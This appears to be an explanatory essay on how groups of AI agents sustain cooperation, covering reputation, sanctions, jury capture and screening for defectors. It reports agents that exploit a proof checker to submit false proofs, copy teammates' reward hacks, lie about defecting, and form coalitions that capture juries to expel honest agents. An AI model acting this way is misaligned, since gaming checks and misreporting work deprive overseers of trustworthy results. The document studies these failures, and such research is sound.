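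The defence was less reliable in a second game. Agents based on five models again helped the greedy agent much less than they helped each other, but DeepSeek-V3.1 agents in chat mode helped it every time and each other 68 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agents helped it in half of their encounters and each other in 23 per cent.

These results depend partly on the framework, especially for weaker models. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the gossip messages with a bare 0 or 1 and gave the agents no convention for reading it, cooperation dropped sharply for most models. The main experiments also gave the agents two methods from game theory for finding an equilibrium. Without these methods, DeepSeek's reasoning mode and o4-mini cooperated fully, but Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi-K2 cooperated less. Without the written reflections, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B stopped cooperating altogether.

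### Reputation with a choice of partners

Agents in ALIGN had to play whomever they met, but in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025), they could choose their partners. In its system, RepuNet, each agent describes its own reputation and every partner's in words and with a score from −1 to 1. Agents update these reputations after each meeting or piece of gossip and decide whether to keep the partner. The experiment had 20 agents based on GPT-4o mini. Prompts described ten as altruistic and ten as self-interested people who often pursue their own gain at others' expense.

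In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the group cooperated 93 per cent of the time with RepuNet and 9 per cent without it. Ren and colleagues got similar results with two other models, and with the original model in an investment game and a voluntary energy-saving programme. Agents with high scores formed clusters and cut their links to agents with low scores. The self-interested agents also changed their behaviour. If all 20 agents played equally often and the altruists always cooperated, the self-interested ones must have cooperated about 86 per cent of the time. No defectors joined later, so the experiment doesn't show how an established group would treat a newcomer.

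Gossip mattered much less in RepuNet than in ALIGN. Without gossip, cooperation was still 90 per cent, but without reputations it fell to 46 per cent. RepuNet's agents could meet the same partner again and judge from experience, whereas ALIGN's agents depended on reports from others. RepuNet's gossip also gave little warning, since about 90 per cent of it in the energy-saving programme was positive. The prompts made agents assess their own reputation after every meeting, which may explain part of RepuNet's success. Ren and colleagues didn't test whether this reminder would have an effect without the information about partners.

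### Familiar games and simple defectors

Games are easier to study than agents at work because researchers know a selfish player's best choice, can change one rule at a time and can repeat the game. But the payoffs are only points, and many of these games appear in the models' training data. CoopEval's prompts avoid the games' names and label the choices A0 and A1, but Gemini 3 Flash still identified the Prisoner's Dilemma in its reasoning. The models did best in that game, perhaps because it is simple or because it appears so often in their training data.

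Small changes in wording can also affect how agents behave. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), some models cooperated when merely told that a score of their similarity to the other player existed but was unavailable. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues got broadly the same behaviour from Llama 3.3 70B and o1-mini when they retold their game as a story, but they didn't repeat the check with the other models. A platform that relies on agents reading its rules as intended would have to test how each new model responds to the wording.

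The studies also cover few models, none released after 2025, and their defectors are simple. ALIGN's greedy agent didn't lie or build a good reputation before defecting. In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues let donors misreport their actions, and some agents based on Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Maverick defected and then claimed to have helped. Recipients could still contradict them, and the liars earned lower payoffs. A defector with an accomplice among the recipients would be harder to catch, because the accomplice could confirm the lie.

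Tewolde lists deceptive and exploitative adversaries among the cases still to be tested. The agents in CoopEval, ALIGN and RepuNet also had stable identities, so no defector could return under a new name or control several agents at once. Someone with many agents could outvote the others when a group chooses its mediator. The others could still decline to delegate to that mediator, but they would then face the original dilemma again.

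## What happens when cheating starts inside a working group of AI agents?

CoopEval, ALIGN and RepuNet put their agents into games built around a dilemma. In 2026, Google DeepMind saw agents start to defect while doing mathematics, in a run that wasn't designed to test honesty (Paglieri et al., *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, 2026).

### Twenty-seven minutes

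The group had 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 71 conjectures to prove, some simple and others unsolved problems (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 472*). The agents wrote their proofs in Lean 4, a language in which software can check every step. They could post on a public board, message each other and read a shared library, to which the platform automatically added every proof that passed its checker. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that the checker would detect any attempt and give it no credit.

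In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems honestly. Then one of them found a flaw in the checker and began to submit false proofs. The proofs passed and went into the library, where other agents studied them and learned the method. The agents got through the remaining 34 problems in the next 27 minutes, about twice the earlier pace.

Of the 100 agents, nine, whom Paglieri and colleagues call exploiters, dismissed the rule outright. Five more, the converts, refused to cheat at first but later did. Twenty-four whistleblowers refused to cheat and tried to stop the agents that did. The other 62 never noticed the cheating and kept working on hard proofs until no problems were left.

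The agents that switched to cheating had been told it wouldn't pay, but they believed the evidence in the library, which showed an expected penalty of zero. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* quotes one that had watched others cheat without consequences and concluded that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". The platform also locked each problem to whoever submitted a proof first, so an honest agent could work for a long time on a proof and lose the credit to a false one.

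The whistleblowers worked hard to resist the cheating. One, prover-beta, audited the library, privately warned three other agents, filed bug reports demanding disqualifications, and announced that it would prove nothing more until somebody restored the rules. Another, prover-rho, confirmed the flaw, declined to use it, posted a public warning, and left. Several whistleblowers submitted technical fixes, as did some of the agents that had cheated.

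None of this stopped the cheating. The reports went to a feedback address that nobody monitored during the run, and the agents couldn't dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise the agent that submitted it. Prover-beta's boycott couldn't punish only the cheats, just as withholding a contribution can't in a public goods game, and it left them with one fewer competitor.

Paglieri and colleagues saw the same behaviour in other independent runs. They argue that repairing checkers one flaw at a time won't be enough, and they recommend graduated sanctions and ways to settle disputes, in the spirit of Ostrom's principles. But a case study can't separate the causes, because the agents that switched to cheating had seen a working method, had seen it go unpunished and were losing a race, all within half an hour.

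### What one accepted cheat does

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) separated some of these causes in 17 preregistered experiments. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, which every correct solution failed. Vaid instructed agents not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent either submitted correct code that failed or reported the bad test. The experiments used 20,111 agents in all, about four fifths of them running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

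Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams of 4 and 16 that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Lone agents who read that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members who didn't read it cheated in 4 of 68.

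Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. This comparison probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because cheats appear first on problems where cheating is tempting anyway. A later experiment avoided this by planting the cheats. The share of gpt-5.6-luna agents that cheated rose from 44 per cent with no accepted cheat in the record to 96 per cent with one. It rose from 9 to 86 per cent for the older gpt-4.1, and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra.

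For these agents, the label "accepted" may help a behavior spread, as higher earnings do in replicator dynamics. The agents often cited acceptance as a reason to copy in their written reasoning, which supports this explanation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that an agent in the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face likewise justified continuing by pointing out that its peers were doing it. But written reasoning can leave out what actually influenced a model, so Vaid relies more on experiments that changed only the label.

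Those experiments show that approval partly explains why agents copy cheating. Agents copied a cheat labelled "accepted" far more often than the same cheat labelled "rejected" or left unlabelled, but most agents still copied a rejected one. An example gives agents a method as well as permission, and a method is useful when every honest solution fails. Even without being shown how to cheat, 14 per cent of agents did so after seeing six honest teammates fail the bad test, compared with none of those that saw an empty record.

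Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two small open models. The difference may reflect how the models were trained, but it's too early to rank developers, because Vaid tested only one Anthropic model. Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

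### How far it carries

An agent that has cheated once may cheat again even when the record no longer shows an accepted cheat. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record, in the same conversation as the first. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70 per cent cheated on the second, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. The habit mostly did not carry over to fresh agents, so restarting agents between tasks might remove much of it.

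Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. The system did not label any code as accepted. The share of cheats rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and agents without one cheated 2 per cent of the time.

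Cheating reached 34 per cent of agents in networks with random links and 26 per cent in clustered ones, where an agent's neighbours are also each other's neighbours. The experiment was too small to show whether this difference is real. A real difference would fit the models of cooperation among fixed neighbours, in which clusters slow the spread of defectors. On a second problem in the same networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so a cheat that spreads widely on one task may not spread on another.

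### A warning has to come early

The whistleblowers at DeepMind warned others about proofs that the checker had already accepted. Vaid's results suggest that this was the worst time to warn them. When the record contained an unlabelled cheat, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a single message in the team chat pointed out the faulty test and the rule. When the system had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent cheated after the same message.

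More warnings reduced cheating when the system gave no signal for or against it. When an unlabelled record contained one cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated if they saw no warning, 12 if they saw one and 2 if they saw two. The warning's position also mattered. When an honest agent put a note in the record above its own code, 78 of 84 agents still copied the cheat, compared with 81 without the note. In the large networks, warnings from the planted honest agents held cheating to 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent when those agents stayed silent.

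Agents were about as likely to copy a cheating agent's approach whether or not it recommended that approach in a chat message (53 of 84 copied it with the message, against 54 without). Defectors' messages may therefore be a smaller danger in such teams than an automatic system that approves their work.

### Should a group punish in public?

Reputation works only if agents learn how others have behaved, and punishment deters onlookers only if they know about it. But if agents copy what they see, publicizing cheating can also spread it.

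One of Vaid's experiments comes close to testing a public sanction. Below the accepted cheat, the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the offender had been penalised. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In the experiment with planted cheats, 44 per cent of agents running on the same model cheated when they saw no accepted cheat, so the announced penalty offset just over half of the increase caused by the example. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different experiments, but a group that publicised offences and their penalties could end up with more cheating than one that hid the offences.

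Better detection alone didn't solve the problem either. Vaid had an AI reviewer read each submission, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always labeled "rejected", 59 cheated. Some of the 59 might have cheated without seeing one, and Vaid lists no comparison group for this experiment to show how many.

The communities that Ostrom studied didn't have this difficulty. Every farmer on an irrigation channel already knows how to leave the gate open too long, so the only thing they learn from a public fine is that somebody is watching. But other agents don't already know about a flaw in a checker, so showing them the offence reveals it to them.

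A group of agents could publish the offender's name, the verdict and the penalty, but withhold the code. Indirect reciprocity needs only that information, since even simple standing doesn't depend on how a member defected. Vaid's chat warnings worked similarly, identifying the faulty test and the rule. No one has tested whether removing a rejected cheat from the record would stop it from spreading.

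Secrecy also has drawbacks. It could keep agents from discovering fraud as Prover-beta did, by reading false proofs in the library, and members who can't see the evidence can't tell whether a conviction was fair. One compromise is to show the evidence to whoever judges the case and anyone who appeals, but not to agents working on similar tasks. Vaid recommends acting earlier, by labelling work as accepted only after it has also passed hidden tests.

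### Agents with the power to retract and expel

On 4 December 2026 Google DeepMind posted a follow-up, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, which gave agents the enforcement powers that the whistleblowers had lacked. Agents could review each other's work, and juries of agents could impose sanctions, including retracting a proof and expelling its author. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026), the study again used 100 agents and 71 conjectures, with most agents running on newer Gemini 4 models. It compared 37 conditions in more than 200 simulations.

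Without these powers, between 44 and 50 per cent of proofs were fraudulent, which matches the original run, where 34 of 71 problems (48 per cent) went to the cheats. Although nobody had told them to monitor each other, agents with these powers retracted every fraudulent proof and expelled every offender in the runs that tested this, and they sanctioned no honest agent.

This is much better than most human groups do in Fehr and Gächter's game, where contributors are sometimes fined too. Mathematics helps because an agent can check a suspicious proof and reach a definite answer, while a player who sees a low contribution has to guess the reason for it. Retraction also removes the example from the library, where Vaid's rejected cheats remained.

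Agents with similar powers have done worse when a sanction hurts the group. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents shared a fishery and could write laws, penalise excessive catches or remove a member. When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the share of groups that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points. When there were too few fish to feed everyone, the advantage disappeared. The agents proposed laws that would have saved the group, including some that would have removed members, but then voted those laws down.

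### How large a bloc can capture a jury?

DeepMind's system failed when about half of the agents belonged to a coordinated dishonest coalition, which could take over peer juries and use them to expel honest agents. The trouble starts near that share because jurors are chosen at random, so a coalition's share of jury seats is, on average, the same as its share of all agents.

Suppose that a jury of five decides by simple majority, that each juror is a random draw from a large group, and that 20 per cent of the group is dishonest and votes together. The bloc wins if it holds three, four or five seats. The chances of these are 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² = 0.0512, then 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.0064, and 0.2⁵ = 0.0003, which add up to about 6 per cent. The same calculation for other cases gives the chance that the bloc has a majority:

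| Dishonest share of the group | Jury of 5 | Jury of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 6% | 1% |
| **33%** | 21% | 12% |
| **40%** | 32% | 25% |
| **50%** | 50% | 50% |
| **60%** | 68% | 75% |

A larger jury resembles the group more closely, which protects honest members when they are in the majority and harms them when they are in the minority. If exactly half the group is honest, the jury's size makes no difference as long as it is odd.

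Expulsion makes an even split between honest and dishonest agents a tipping point. Suppose 50 of 100 agents are dishonest and they expel ten honest ones. They now make up 56 per cent of the group and hold a majority on 65 per cent of eleven-member juries, so the next expulsion is easier. If the honest agents get ahead first, the same process favours them.

Smaller blocs can still do damage by bringing false charges repeatedly. A bloc that makes up 20 per cent of the group and brings 20 false charges before separate juries of five has a 70 per cent chance of winning at least one. With juries of eleven, the chance is 21 per cent. A penalty for false accusations would discourage such attempts, but it would also discourage honest agents who aren't sure of their case.

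A group could instead require four votes out of five to expel an agent. The 20 per cent bloc then holds enough seats to expel an innocent agent in only 0.7 per cent of juries. But it now needs two seats to block an expulsion, and it holds at least two in 26 per cent of juries.

All these figures hold only if honest jurors never make mistakes. If each honest juror misjudges one case in ten, independently of the others, a group with 20 per cent dishonest members reaches a wrong verdict 14 per cent of the time with five jurors and 6 per cent with eleven. Copies of one model are likely to misjudge the same cases, in which case adding jurors helps less.

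A bloc may grow less through copied cheating than Vaid's copying rates suggest. The reviewer that rejected 171 of 172 cheats ran on gpt-5.6-luna, the same model as the agents that readily copied them. An agent that cheats on its own task may still convict another cheater, which a member of a coordinated coalition won't do. An operator can reach half the seats faster with a Sybil attack, since it needs only 80 copies of its own agent to match 80 honest ones.

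In DeepMind's simulations, independent juries and juries of designated "police" agents resisted capture better than ordinary peer juries. A bloc's size matters much less when its members can't serve as jurors. With police juries, this protection depends on who appoints the police.

### Why another limit is one third

A stricter limit applies to Byzantine agreement, the computer science problem of getting the honest members of a network to make the same decision when others may lie. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) that, with ordinary messages, agreement is possible only if fewer than one third of the members are dishonest, so a group of 100 can tolerate at most 33.

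In a group of three, one liar can prevent the two honest members from agreeing. For example, Ann has to tell Ben and Dirk whether to expel somebody, and the two then compare notes. Ann tells Ben "expel", but Dirk tells Ben that she told him "keep". Either Ann is honest and Dirk is lying, in which case Ben should follow Ann, or Ann told them different things and Dirk is reporting truthfully. Ben receives the same messages either way, so he has to follow Ann in both cases. By the same reasoning, an honest Dirk has to follow what Ann told him. If Ann is the liar, Ben therefore chooses "expel" and Dirk chooses "keep".

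A jury on a platform avoids this because the platform's software counts each vote once and announces one verdict to everybody. No juror can show Ben a vote to convict and Dirk a vote to acquit, so an honest majority on the jury is enough. Digital signatures also remove much of the difficulty. If Ann has to sign her messages, Ben and Dirk can show each other what she sent. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved that the one-third limit no longer applies when messages are signed.

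The two limits also differ in what they guarantee. When fewer than one third of the members are dishonest, a Byzantine protocol always brings the honest members to the same decision if messages arrive on time, but that decision can still be wrong. A random jury with an honest majority reaches the right verdict if its honest members judge correctly, but when 20 per cent of agents are dishonest, about one in seventeen five-member juries lacks an honest majority.

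### When the enforcer cheats

The jury's advantage disappears if the platform that counts the votes is dishonest. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) tested this in a simulated society of agents from three organisations. In one arrangement, a single host enforced the rules. While the host was honest, the system blocked all 69 attempted offences. When one organisation controlled the host and cheated, one of its agents committed 71 offences over five runs. The host upheld none of the 42 complaints that agents filed and all 55 false reports against innocent agents.

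When the organisations ran the enforcement jointly, C's cheating achieved nothing. The system blocked 129 attempted offences, and none of the 55 false reports led to a sanction. C's own agents had reason to prefer joint enforcement, because under the dishonest host they had been the victims of 39 of the 71 offences and had filed 15 of the complaints that the host ignored.

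## How accurate must a test of character be before it helps?

Juries, fines and reputations deal with defectors who are already members. A group that could recognise defectors before admitting them would need its juries less often. The economist Robert Frank argued in the 1980s that people can recognise defectors to some extent, and that this is why honesty can benefit a person even in one-off dealings where nobody would catch a cheat.

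### Honesty that shows

Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, starts with blushing. A blush may give away a lie, which is embarrassing at the time, but people can safely trust someone known to blush. Frank's *Passions Within Reason* (1988) extends the argument to emotions such as guilt and anger. Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* that guilt can keep people from cheating even when a cool calculation favours it, and that others who can see this trait in them will want to do business with them.

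One of Frank's examples, which Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* retells, is a restaurant whose two partners could each cheat the other undetected. In Frank's numbers for such a venture, each partner earns 4 if both are honest and 2 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 6 and the victim earns nothing. This is the donation game with b = 4 and c = 2, plus 2 that each partner gets anyway.

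Let h be the share of honest people. If nobody can tell the types apart, an honest person averages 4h and a cheat averages 6h + 2(1 − h), or 2 + 4h. Cheats always earn 2 more, so honesty dies out. If everyone's type is visible, honest people deal only with each other and earn 4, while cheats can deal only with other cheats and earn 2.

Now suppose that people can see a partner's type only if they pay 1 to inspect the partner. An honest person who inspects always finds an honest partner and ends up with 3. One who doesn't inspect averages 4h, where h is the honest share of the population, and this is more than 3 whenever h is over three quarters.

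When 90 per cent of people are honest, skipping the inspection earns 3.6, so nobody inspects. Cheats then average 5.6 and become more common. When 60 per cent are honest, skipping it earns only 2.4, so every honest person inspects, and cheats earn 2 and become rarer. The population settles at 75 per cent honest, where honest people earn 3 whether they inspect or not. If two thirds of them inspect, a cheat meets an honest partner who hasn't inspected a quarter of the time and also averages 3.

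Inspection in this model never makes a mistake, but a quarter of the population still cheats. The price of inspection determines how many do. Lowering it to 0.4 raises the honest share to 90 per cent. This fits Frank's *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, which concludes that a society has more defectors when detection is more expensive.

A group that tests each member once, on entry, can avoid this outcome. Members no longer choose whether to inspect, and one test covers all their later dealings. If the test costs 1 and a member has ten dealings, each dealing earns 3.9 instead of 3.

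### Gauthier's translucent agents

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier made a similar argument about rational choice. He contrasted straightforward maximisers, who do whatever pays best at each moment, with constrained maximisers, who cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate, even when cheating would pay more. Two constrained maximisers who recognise each other will still cooperate in the last round of a series, where straightforward maximisers would defect.

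MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines the argument that acquiring this disposition is rational because it gives an agent the best results attainable in dealings with others who share it. Agents get these results only if others can recognize their disposition. Gauthier assumed that people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their disposition better than by guessing but not with certainty.

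How much better depends on the game. Take b = 3 and c = 1, and let r be the share of constrained maximisers. Let m be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and e the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools one of them. A constrained maximiser then averages 2rm − (1 − r)e and a straightforward one averages 3re. The constrained do better when

m/e > 1 + 1/(2r).

If half the population is constrained, mutual recognition has to be more than twice as likely as being fooled. The ratio has to exceed 6 if a tenth is constrained, and 51 if one in a hundred is. The more honest people there are, the less accurate their judgement needs to be, but in Frank's model they also have less reason to put effort into judging others.

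Critics object that the argument shows only that people benefit from appearing constrained. A straightforward maximiser who could pass for a constrained one every time would get 3 from each constrained partner, while truly constrained maximisers get 2 from each other. In the formula, e would then be at least as large as m, so the condition could never hold. Gauthier's defence is that people are translucent, so others sometimes see through pretenders, who therefore do worse than people who really have the disposition. But whether people are translucent enough is an empirical question. Gauthier also left open how choosing a disposition could bind someone later, which the emotions Frank describes would explain. By 2013 Gauthier had stopped describing morality as constrained maximisation.

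### Green beards and secret handshakes

Biologists know the problem of pretenders from the green-beard effect, in which a hypothetical gene gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2005) explain in *Altruists with Green Beards* that this would protect cooperators because they could help only each other, so defectors would get nothing and die out. The protection fails once somebody has the beard without the urge to help.

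In *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990), the economist Arthur Robson analysed what he called the secret handshake, a signal that doesn't reduce the sender's payoff. Suppose a population of defectors is playing the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, so everyone earns 0. A few mutants appear who give the signal, help anyone who returns it and refuse everyone else. They earn 2 from each other and lose nothing to the rest, so they spread. Then a second kind of mutant appears that gives the signal but helps nobody. It earns 3 from each mutant of the first kind it meets, so it spreads even faster, until everyone gives the signal, nobody helps and everyone earns 0 again.

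Robson's result concerns a different kind of game, with several stable outcomes, where the handshake can move a population from a worse outcome to a better one. Maynard Smith's mice are in such a game when K is above 1. If K is 2, a timid mouse that shares a haystack with another timid mouse leaves one and a half times as many descendants as an aggressive mouse that takes over a timid one's haystack. A mouse that gave the signal and then attacked would therefore do worse than one that stayed timid. A signal that takes no effort to give can be enough when the parties only need to find each other, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma a defector gains by copying it.

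A signal can also stay honest because it costs more to fake than to give sincerely. In a single round with b = 3 and c = 1, acceptance is worth 2 to a cooperator and 3 to a defector. A signal separates the two if it costs cooperators less than 2 and defectors more than 3. If it costs both the same, any price high enough to put off defectors will put off cooperators too. (An entry fee can work in a longer game only because loyal members stay longer than raiders.)

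Frank's emotions would fit this description if showing sympathy were easy for those who feel it and hard for everyone else. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) point out in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* that if giving the signal is merely harder for defectors, or harms them more, any mutation that removes this disadvantage will eventually spread. Collins raises a related doubt, since many psychopaths appear trustworthy. If cheats fail only because people eventually find them out, reputation protects cooperators and the emotional signal matters less.

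*Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes the likely result as an arms race between reading others and manipulating them, which may end in a standoff or in an advantage for either side. The stakes in the donation game favour manipulation, because a defector gains 3 by deceiving a cooperator, while the cooperator saves only 1 by seeing through the deception.

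### Can people tell?

In 1993, Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested how well people could predict whether strangers would cooperate. They had 99 students talk in groups of three strangers for half an hour. The students knew they would then play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and they could promise to cooperate, but the promises weren't binding. Each student then chose whether to cooperate with each of the other two and guessed what those two would do. The guesses were right more often than would be expected by chance.

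Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three more experiments of this kind and pooled them with the original and two earlier replications. They measured accuracy by an odds ratio, which compares the odds of predicting cooperation from a cooperator with the odds of predicting it from a defector. A ratio of 1 is no better than guessing. The pooled ratio was 2.19, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57. Results ranged from 0.90 in one of the new experiments to 4.00 in another. These figures exclude players who announced that they would defect, whom everyone believed.

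Suppose people correctly predict cooperation from 80 per cent of cooperators, which is odds of 4 to 1. With an odds ratio of 2.19, the odds for defectors are 4 divided by 2.19, or 1.83 to 1, so people also predict cooperation from about 65 per cent of defectors. They therefore catch about 35 per cent of defectors and wrongly suspect 20 per cent of cooperators.

That isn't accurate enough to protect cooperators in the donation game when help is worth 3 to the recipient and costs the giver 1. If nearly everyone is a cooperator and helps only those who seem cooperative, a cooperator gives and receives help 80 per cent of the time, for an average payoff of 1.6. A defector receives help 65 per cent of the time and gives none, for an average of about 1.9. Help would have to be worth a little over five times its cost before cooperators did better than defectors.

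Fehr and Fischbacher found the same pattern in actual play. Their subjects predicted others' choices better than chance, yet selfish players earned more than conditional cooperators. Fehr and Fischbacher concluded that such experiments don't support the green-beard account of how cooperation evolved, a reading that Frank (2005) took up in a reply, *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?*

Cooperators could protect themselves by being stricter about whom they help. If they helped only half of the cooperators they met, then at the same odds ratio they would help about 31 per cent of defectors. Cooperators would then earn 1.00 on average and defectors 0.94. Defectors could no longer spread, but cooperators would earn half of what they get when everybody helps.

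People may do worse still when they don't know that a test is coming. Manson and colleagues had 105 students chat for ten minutes in groups of three and only then told them about a Prisoner's Dilemma. The students guessed 109 of 206 decisions correctly, or 53 per cent, compared with the 108.1 expected by chance. Two thirds of the decisions were cooperative, so a student who always guessed "cooperate" would have been right more often. In 87 per cent of cases, students guessed that a partner would treat them as they had just treated that partner.

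Over 90 per cent of the students treated both partners alike, so there was a consistent tendency to detect. An earlier experiment had linked crossed arms, leaning back, and touching one's hands or face to selfish play, but these gestures didn't predict who would defect here. Other students watched the conversations on video. Those who hadn't been told about the game in advance were right 56 per cent of the time, against 51 per cent expected by chance, a difference too small to rule out luck.

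The two kinds of experiment may measure different skills. Players who know about the game and can talk about it can judge each other's promises, which is closer to lie detection than to reading character. Players who only make small talk have no promises to judge, so they must judge the person. The review *Can We Detect Cooperators by Looking at Their Face?* finds small but real accuracy after conversations or video clips, and less from photographs. On this evidence, an interview is a weak test of what a stranger will do, and an even weaker test of their lasting disposition.

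### The arithmetic of screening

Groups can use better tests than an interview. They can judge any test by the share of defectors it catches and by its false positive rate, the share of honest candidates it wrongly rejects. Researchers use the same two measures to score probes, which test for signs of deception inside a neural network.

Suppose 1,000 candidates apply, of whom 100 are defectors. A test that catches 95 per cent of defectors and wrongly rejects 1 per cent of honest candidates admits 5 defectors and 891 honest members. Defectors make up 5/896 of those admitted, or about 0.6 per cent. But the chance that a group of 100 members admitted at this rate has no defectors is (891/896)¹⁰⁰, about 57 per cent, so the chance of at least one is about 43 per cent.

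The same calculation for other tests, again with 10 per cent defectors among the candidates, gives:

| Defectors caught | Honest candidates rejected | Defectors among those admitted | Chance of at least one in a group of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No test** | None | 10% | Over 99% |
| **35% (people's impressions)** | 20% | 8% | Over 99% |
| **60%** | 1% | 4% | 99% |
| **95%** | 1% | 0.6% | 43% |
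| **99%** | 1% | 0.1% | 11% |
| **99.9%** | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |

The row for people's impressions uses the example calculated from the pooled odds ratio. Judging candidates by impression would turn away a fifth of the honest ones and barely change the share of defectors.

The last column assumes that members are drawn independently from a large pool, so one defector passing the test doesn't make another more likely to pass. This assumption fails for copies of a single AI agent, which tend to pass or fail together.

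Suppose candidates must pass three independent tests, each of which catches 60 per cent of defectors. Only 0.4³, or 6.4 per cent, of defectors get through, which is nearly as good as one test that catches 95 per cent. If each test wrongly rejects 1 per cent of honest candidates, the three together reject about 3 per cent. If all three tests miss the same defectors, the second and third catch no additional ones.

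### One defector, or a majority of them

A group should decide whether to worry more about the share of defectors or the chance of having any by how much damage one defector can do. In a donation game with good records, a single defector soon stops getting help, so the group loses little if 0.6 per cent of its members are defectors. In the DeepMind run, by contrast, one agent's false proofs were enough to teach others to cheat. A group open to that kind of damage has to look at the chance of having any defectors, shown in the last column. To bring that chance below 5 per cent, it needs a test that catches more than 99.5 per cent of defectors.

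A much weaker test can protect a jury. Suppose 40 per cent of candidates belong to a dishonest bloc. Without screening, the bloc would hold a majority on 25 per cent of eleven-member juries. A test that catches 60 per cent of the bloc and rejects 1 per cent of honest candidates cuts the bloc's share of the remaining candidates to 21 per cent, and its chance of a majority on a jury to under 2 per cent. Some members of the bloc will still pass the test, but they can seldom decide a verdict.

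### When defectors are rare

An accurate test can do more harm than good if few candidates are defectors. With 100 defectors among 1,000 candidates, the 95 per cent test keeps out 95 of them and wrongly rejects 9 honest people. With 10 defectors among 1,000, it keeps out 9.5 on average and wrongly rejects 9.9, so more than half of the people it rejects are honest.

Let d be the share of defectors among the candidates, L the loss from admitting one and G the loss from rejecting an honest candidate. A free test is worth using when

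share of defectors caught / false positive rate > (1 − d)G / (dL).

For the 95 per cent test, the left side is 95. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the right side is 9 when a tenth of candidates are defectors, so the test helps. When only one in a hundred is a defector, the right side is 99, and the test does more harm than good even if it costs nothing to run. But if one defector can do ten times as much harm as a wrongful rejection, the 99 falls to 9.9 and the test is worth using.

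The figures also depend on each candidate applying only once. A defector with a 5 per cent chance of passing has a 64 per cent chance of getting in at least once if it can apply under twenty names and the results are independent. A test that always gives the same agent the same result would stop simple repetition, but the defector could change its behaviour slightly between attempts until it passed. Screening therefore needs the same protection against false names as reputation does, and that protection must be in place before the first candidate applies.

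## What can agents prove to one another by showing code or formal proofs?

People have to judge a stranger by signs such as a blush or a promise, which a defector may learn to fake. A computer program can instead show its partner the code that will determine its choice. Since the 1980s, game theorists have studied what happens when two programs can read each other's code before playing a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

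### A program that helps only its exact copy

Take the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and let each player submit a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's code and then helps or refuses. One simple program compares the partner's code with its own, helps if the two are identical, and otherwise refuses. (It doesn't have to receive its own code as well. As *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) explains, programmers can write programs that reproduce their own text.)

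If both players submit this program, each gets 2. A player who submits anything else against it gets no help and so earns at most 0. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is what Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004 named a program equilibrium. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls the program CliqueBot and traces it to work by Howard and McAfee.

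A mutant could give the secret handshake and then refuse to help. CliqueBot avoids this weakness because its code is both the signal and the behaviour, so a mutant that refused to help CliqueBots would no longer match them. CliqueBots would also spread among defectors from any starting number, because they lose nothing by refusing to help defectors and get 2 whenever they meet each other.

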